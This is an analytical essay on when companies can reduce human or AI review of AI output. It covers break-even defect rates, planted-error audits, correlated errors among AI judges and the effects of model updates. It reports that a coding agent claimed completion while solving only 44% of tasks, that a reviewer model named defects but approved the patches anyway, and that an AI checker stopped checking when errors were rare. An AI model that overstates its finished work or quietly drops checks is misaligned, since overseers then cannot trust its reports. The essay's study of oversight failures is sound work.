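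Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for each one caught. If 5% of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $100, the reviewer again catches half the errors and bonuses cost an average of $2.50 per item, no matter how rare real errors are. This works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Planting errors also lets the company measure its detection rate, which most companies in the earlier cases did not do.

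Most reviewers earn a salary, so these sums are only illustrations. But a salaried reviewer still gains little from careful work that nobody will notice, and people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even if they are trying. According to Wharton, a company may rationally delay adopting better AI, accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. It can also look for AI with predictable weak spots, so that people know where to look most carefully.

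Replacing the person with an AI reviewer doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model checked figures that another AI had copied from company accounts. Its instructions gave the error rate, the cost of looking up a figure and the cost of letting an error through. At those costs, checking every figure was worthwhile if the error rate was above 4.5%. In almost every review, the model checked either all the figures or none, and it switched from none to all near that rate. An AI reviewer told that errors are rare may therefore stop checking, as Deming's rule would recommend. This result comes from one model given explicit costs, so other AI reviewers may behave differently.

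### When other people bear the harm

The break-even rate in Deming's rule also depends on how much of the harm the company bears. The rate was 5% for a $50 check that catches half of the defects, when each escape does $2,000 of harm. If the company bears only a quarter of that harm, an escape costs it $500, and the rate rises to 20%.

Suppose that 10% of a company's AI decisions are wrong, and that checking a decision costs $50 and prevents $100 of harm on average. Checking is worthwhile overall, but only $25 of that harm would fall on the company. By dropping the check, the company gains $25 per decision on average, while other people lose $75.

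The table shows how the break-even defect rate depends on both the detection rate and the company's share of the harm.

| Detection rate | Company bears all the harm | Half | A quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

A company with inattentive reviewers and little liability would save money by leaving work unchecked even if almost half of it was wrong.

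### Four conditions in the earlier cases

Reduced inspection worked best where the process was stable, people agreed on what counted as a defect, missed defects were found quickly, and the maker paid for them. The table compares the main cases from before AI-written code.

| Case | Stable process | Agreed defects | Quick reports | Maker paid | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric's telephone parts | Mostly | Yes | Probably | Yes, within the Bell System | Less inspection, no known harm |
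| Polio vaccine, 1955 | No | Yes | Within weeks | Partly | 11 deaths |
| Japanese memory chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some buyers stopped inspecting |
| Boeing's door plug | Not for rare jobs | Yes | No | Partly | Accident, uncertain link to the cuts |
| Mammograms in the MASAI trial | Yes | Mostly | No | Mostly patients | No large rise in missed cancers |
| Cigna's claims | Yes | No | No | Mostly patients | Unknown error rate |

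Six cases can't show which condition matters most, especially since they differ in many other ways. But MASAI suggests that a good trial can make up for slow reports, because its researchers waited for the missed cancers to appear.

### Model updates and varied tasks

An AI system can be about as steady as a machine tool if the company keeps the model, the instructions and the narrow task the same. Past results are then a reasonable guide to next week's. Sorting invoices is an example, and Meta's use of runbooks to delete unused code comes close.

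A model update can suddenly change the defect rate. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, gave AI reviewers code changes that contained known bugs. The best reviewer caught 47.7% of the bugs with a model from February 2026 and 71.9% with one from July. A company that set its rules in February had a very different reviewer by July. A new model can also be better on average but worse at a particular task.

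By the rule of three, ruling out a defect rate above 1% takes 300 checks without a defect. A company that uses AI for 20 kinds of task would need 6,000 checks after each update to test each kind separately. At ten minutes per check and six updates a year, that is about three full-time jobs, which a large company can easily afford. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 30.

Those figures assume that tasks of the same kind are uniform, but they often aren't. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers performed up to 25.5% worse on one large company's private code than on public projects, partly because finding its bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the system. Large, mixed changes were also harder to review. Tasks also change over time because people give better AI systems harder work, so a company's overall defect rate could stay the same even if the AI improved at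 every task.

tianpan.co recommends a separate tolerance for each type of output, such as 4% for cosmetic faults in documentation and 0.1% for wrong refund decisions. This is sensible, but the sample sizes are too small to enforce the stricter limit. If 1% of a large batch of refund decisions are wrong, ten times the tolerance, a sample of 125 will contain no errors 28% of the time.

Random audits that test people's understanding of the work have the same limit. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that if a quarter of a laboratory's AI-produced research would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 1% would fail, a 99% chance of finding one takes 459 audits.

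Newer statistical methods don't require a stable process. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes rules that choose which decisions to audit, partly based on the AI's confidence, and keep the long-run share of escaped errors below a target no matter how the error rate changes. But the guarantee assumes that audits catch every error in the decisions they check, as Dodge and Romig's tables did. It also applies only to the long-run average, so a bad stretch after an update could still do a lot of damage.

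Sampling also assumes that items behave alike whether or not anyone inspects them, as Volkswagen's emissions software did not.

### Output without an agreed standard

A telephone part either fits its gauge or doesn't, and some AI output has an equally clear standard. A computer can check every step of a formal mathematical proof, and a program can confirm that an invoice adds up. A machine can check every item this way, and nobody needs to understand how the AI found the answer. Catalini and colleagues call this easy verification.

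Much other work has no such test. A report can be accurate but answer the wrong question, and a program can pass its tests but do something the customer did not want. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer without a separate description of what the code should do can only check the code against itself.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) shows how badly AI review can go. Ten AI models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code. Half were wrong because the AI that wrote them had relied on a false assumption, and the other half were correct answers to the same requests. Seven lenient reviewers accepted 77–95% of the wrong versions, while three strict ones rejected 41–58% of the correct versions. The reviewers told the two versions apart in only 4–19% of pairs, depending on the model.

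In signal detection theory, the models differed in their criterion, but all had low sensitivity. Switching from a lenient model to a strict one would stop more bad code but also much more good code. However, the reviewers had limited information and might do better if they knew more about what the customer wanted.

Sometimes an AI reviewer reports a defect and approves the code anyway. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Anthropic's small model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches at its high effort setting, and 16 of those reviews named the defect. The study did not establish why. The model may have treated the defects as too minor to block a patch, which would be more a disagreement about standards than a failure to detect them.

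Factories settled what counted as a defect by writing down the limits before inspection began. Companies could do this for more AI output than they do now, but people will still disagree about some qualities, such as good judgment in a strategy paper. A low defect rate for that kind of work may only mean that the checkers were lenient.

### Faults that take months to appear

Catalini and colleagues point out that an outcome can take anywhere from milliseconds, when a computer rejects a programming error, to years, for a business investment. AI output at the fast end gives better feedback than most factories had. For example, users complain within minutes when a website stops working.

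Slow feedback does more harm when output is high. Suppose an AI system handles 1,000 items a day, and an update introduces a fault in 1% of them. Ten items will be faulty if the first report arrives after a day, and about 1,800 if it arrives after six months.

Delayed feedback also makes automation harder to justify, as in fraud detection. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) simulates a system that may decide cases on its own only while recent random audits show it is reliable. The table gives the results for one set of transactions when the correct answer for each case arrived three periods late.

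| Share of automated cases audited at random | Share of all cases that people reviewed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

In one dataset, cutting the audit rate from 10% to 5% increased the total work, because the audits produced too little fresh evidence to let the system decide alone. In two other datasets, nearly every case went back to people when audit rates were low. A company that cuts its random audits to save labour may therefore lose the evidence that allowed it to automate.

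Nobody knows how well AI reviewers find the faults that take people longest to discover. Yang and colleagues' tests included only bugs that people had already found. The best AI reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before the code was merged, and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

### Who pays for AI errors

A company that runs its own software pays for many of the software's faults through outages, repairs and lost customers. If it cuts review too far, its costs rise, which gives it a reason to reverse the decision. The Japanese chip makers were in roughly this position.

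In other cases most of the harm falls on outsiders. An insurer saves money when it wrongly denies a claim, and a security flaw in a free software library can harm thousands of companies that never paid its author. Catalini and colleagues add that careful checking produces tools and knowledge that competitors can use, so each company checks less than would be best for all of them. Buyers who can't tell checked work from unchecked work may also choose whichever is cheaper.

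Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability and compulsory insurance. In the earlier example, making the company pay for all of the harm would lower its break-even defect rate from 20% to 5%. But liability works only if someone notices the harm and can trace it to the company, so it is weakest for slow and hidden faults, which the company's own statistics also miss.

### Checkers that miss the same faults

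AI makes it cheap to add a second checker, but as with human inspectors, this helps less when both tend to miss the same faults. If each misses a share m of defects, and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m(1 − m).

When the correlation r between two checkers' misses is 0, the checkers are independent, and when r is 1, they miss exactly the same defects. If each checker misses 20% of defects, the share that both miss is 4% when r is 0, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1. At r = 0.5, adding the second checker still cuts missed defects from 20% to 12%, but an independent one would cut them to 4%.

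AI models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. When two models were both wrong on one leaderboard's multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies made them.

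Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation among AI judges choosing the better of two responses. It averaged 0.21 among judges built from small, freely available models and was 0.56 among three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Two of these leading judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The three leading judges were each right about 92% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong about 2% of the time. It was actually wrong 6.7% of the time, hardly better than one judge alone. Adding weaker models made the errors less correlated, but the larger panel was wrong slightly more often on the same test. Using a completely different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models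 built specifically for making decisions were wrong in the same places.

These experiments tested judgments about answers and essays, so the correlation for missed software bugs could be higher or lower. There is also evidence that a model can catch many of its own mistakes. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers asked models to look for vulnerabilities in 89 pieces of their own code, all with mathematically proven security flaws. The models found 70 of the 89, or 79%. They apparently had the information needed to avoid many of the flaws but did not use it when writing the code. All 89 pieces were flawed, so the result doesn't show how often the models would also have rejected good code.

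Checks that use different information are probably more independent than checks by several models reading the same code. A test against real data can expose a mistake that every reader of the code misses. People share blind spots with each other and with AI, so adding a human reviewer does not guarantee an independent check.

### The case for less human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that AI agents should replace compulsory human code review. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their time reviewing code, changes often wait more than a day, and a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews mostly don't find deep bugs. People would still approve high-risk changes, new designs and code for which the law requires a responsible person. Monperrus presents no new experiment, and much of the evidence is about how well AI fixes known problems, which is a different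 skill from finding unknown ones.

The economic case for machine checking is still strong. Suppose an AI review costs $20 and catches 70% of defects. If a missed defect costs $2,000, the review pays for itself when more than 1.4% of items are defective, compared with 5% for the $50 human check that catches half. A machine can also check every item without getting tired.

Good machine checks also make human review less valuable. Human review is worth its cost when 6% of items are defective, but it would lose money if an AI reviewer first removed 70% of those defects, leaving 1.8% of items defective. Human review is even less valuable when people and the AI reviewer tend to miss the same defects, because people would then catch fewer of those that remain.

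A company can also often undo a faulty software change within minutes, unlike a faulty vaccine or aircraft. If this cuts the average cost of an escape from $2,000 to $200, the break-even defect rate for the human check rises from 5% to 50%. Dropping human review is then clearly right for faults that are quick to notice and easy to reverse. The calculation doesn't apply to leaked data or a patient who went without treatment.

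The human reviews that companies are giving up were often poor. Wharton describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did no better on average with an AI tool than without it, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as separate evidence, although the predictions were often based on information the radiologists had also seen. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests automating decisions when the AI is confident and giving people the harder cases.

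*Human PR Review Is Next* (Martin, 2026) describes programming without reading any code. Martin writes the requirements, has several AI models review each change, giving each model different information, and tries out the finished program as a user would. Martin admits that it "isn't safe to stop reading code" but accepts some extra faults in return for speed. A person still checks what the program does, so this is closer to testing a finished telephone than to abandoning inspection.

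An outside check of this kind is important because an AI agent's report that it has finished is poor evidence that it has solved the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports tests of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an independent check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of them.

The optimistic case is therefore convincing for output with clear tests, quick feedback and reversible faults, which includes a lot of everyday software. The case is much weaker for medical claims, security and advice, where the AI reviewer may apply the wrong standard and nobody may find out for years.

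### Predictions that evidence could refute

If the comparison with factories is right, companies and researchers should find the following:

- **Human reviewers will catch a smaller share of planted faults as real AI errors become rarer**, unless they earn something for catching them. A company could compare teams whose AI systems have very different error rates but similar work. Equal detection rates would count against this prediction.
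- **A second AI reviewer from another company will cut missed defects by less than half.** If each reviewer misses 20%, the pair should miss more than 10%. A result below 7% would mean that the correlation is under 0.2 and that combining models works much better than the current evidence suggests.
- **A defect rate measured before a major model update will be a poor guide to the rate afterwards.** If old records predict results across updates as well as they do between updates, companies can keep relying on them and need far fewer checks.
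- **Waiving human review of low-risk code at random will barely change the number of reverts, but will increase the number of security flaws that people find over the next two years.** If careful searches find no more flaws in the unreviewed code, the concern about slow faults is exaggerated, at least for that kind of change.
- **Companies will check most carefully for the errors that cost them money.** An insurer pays for claims it wrongly approves, while patients mostly pay for claims it wrongly denies. If insurers audit both kinds of AI decision equally often and catch the same share of errors in each, then who bears the harm matters less than the break-even rule implies.
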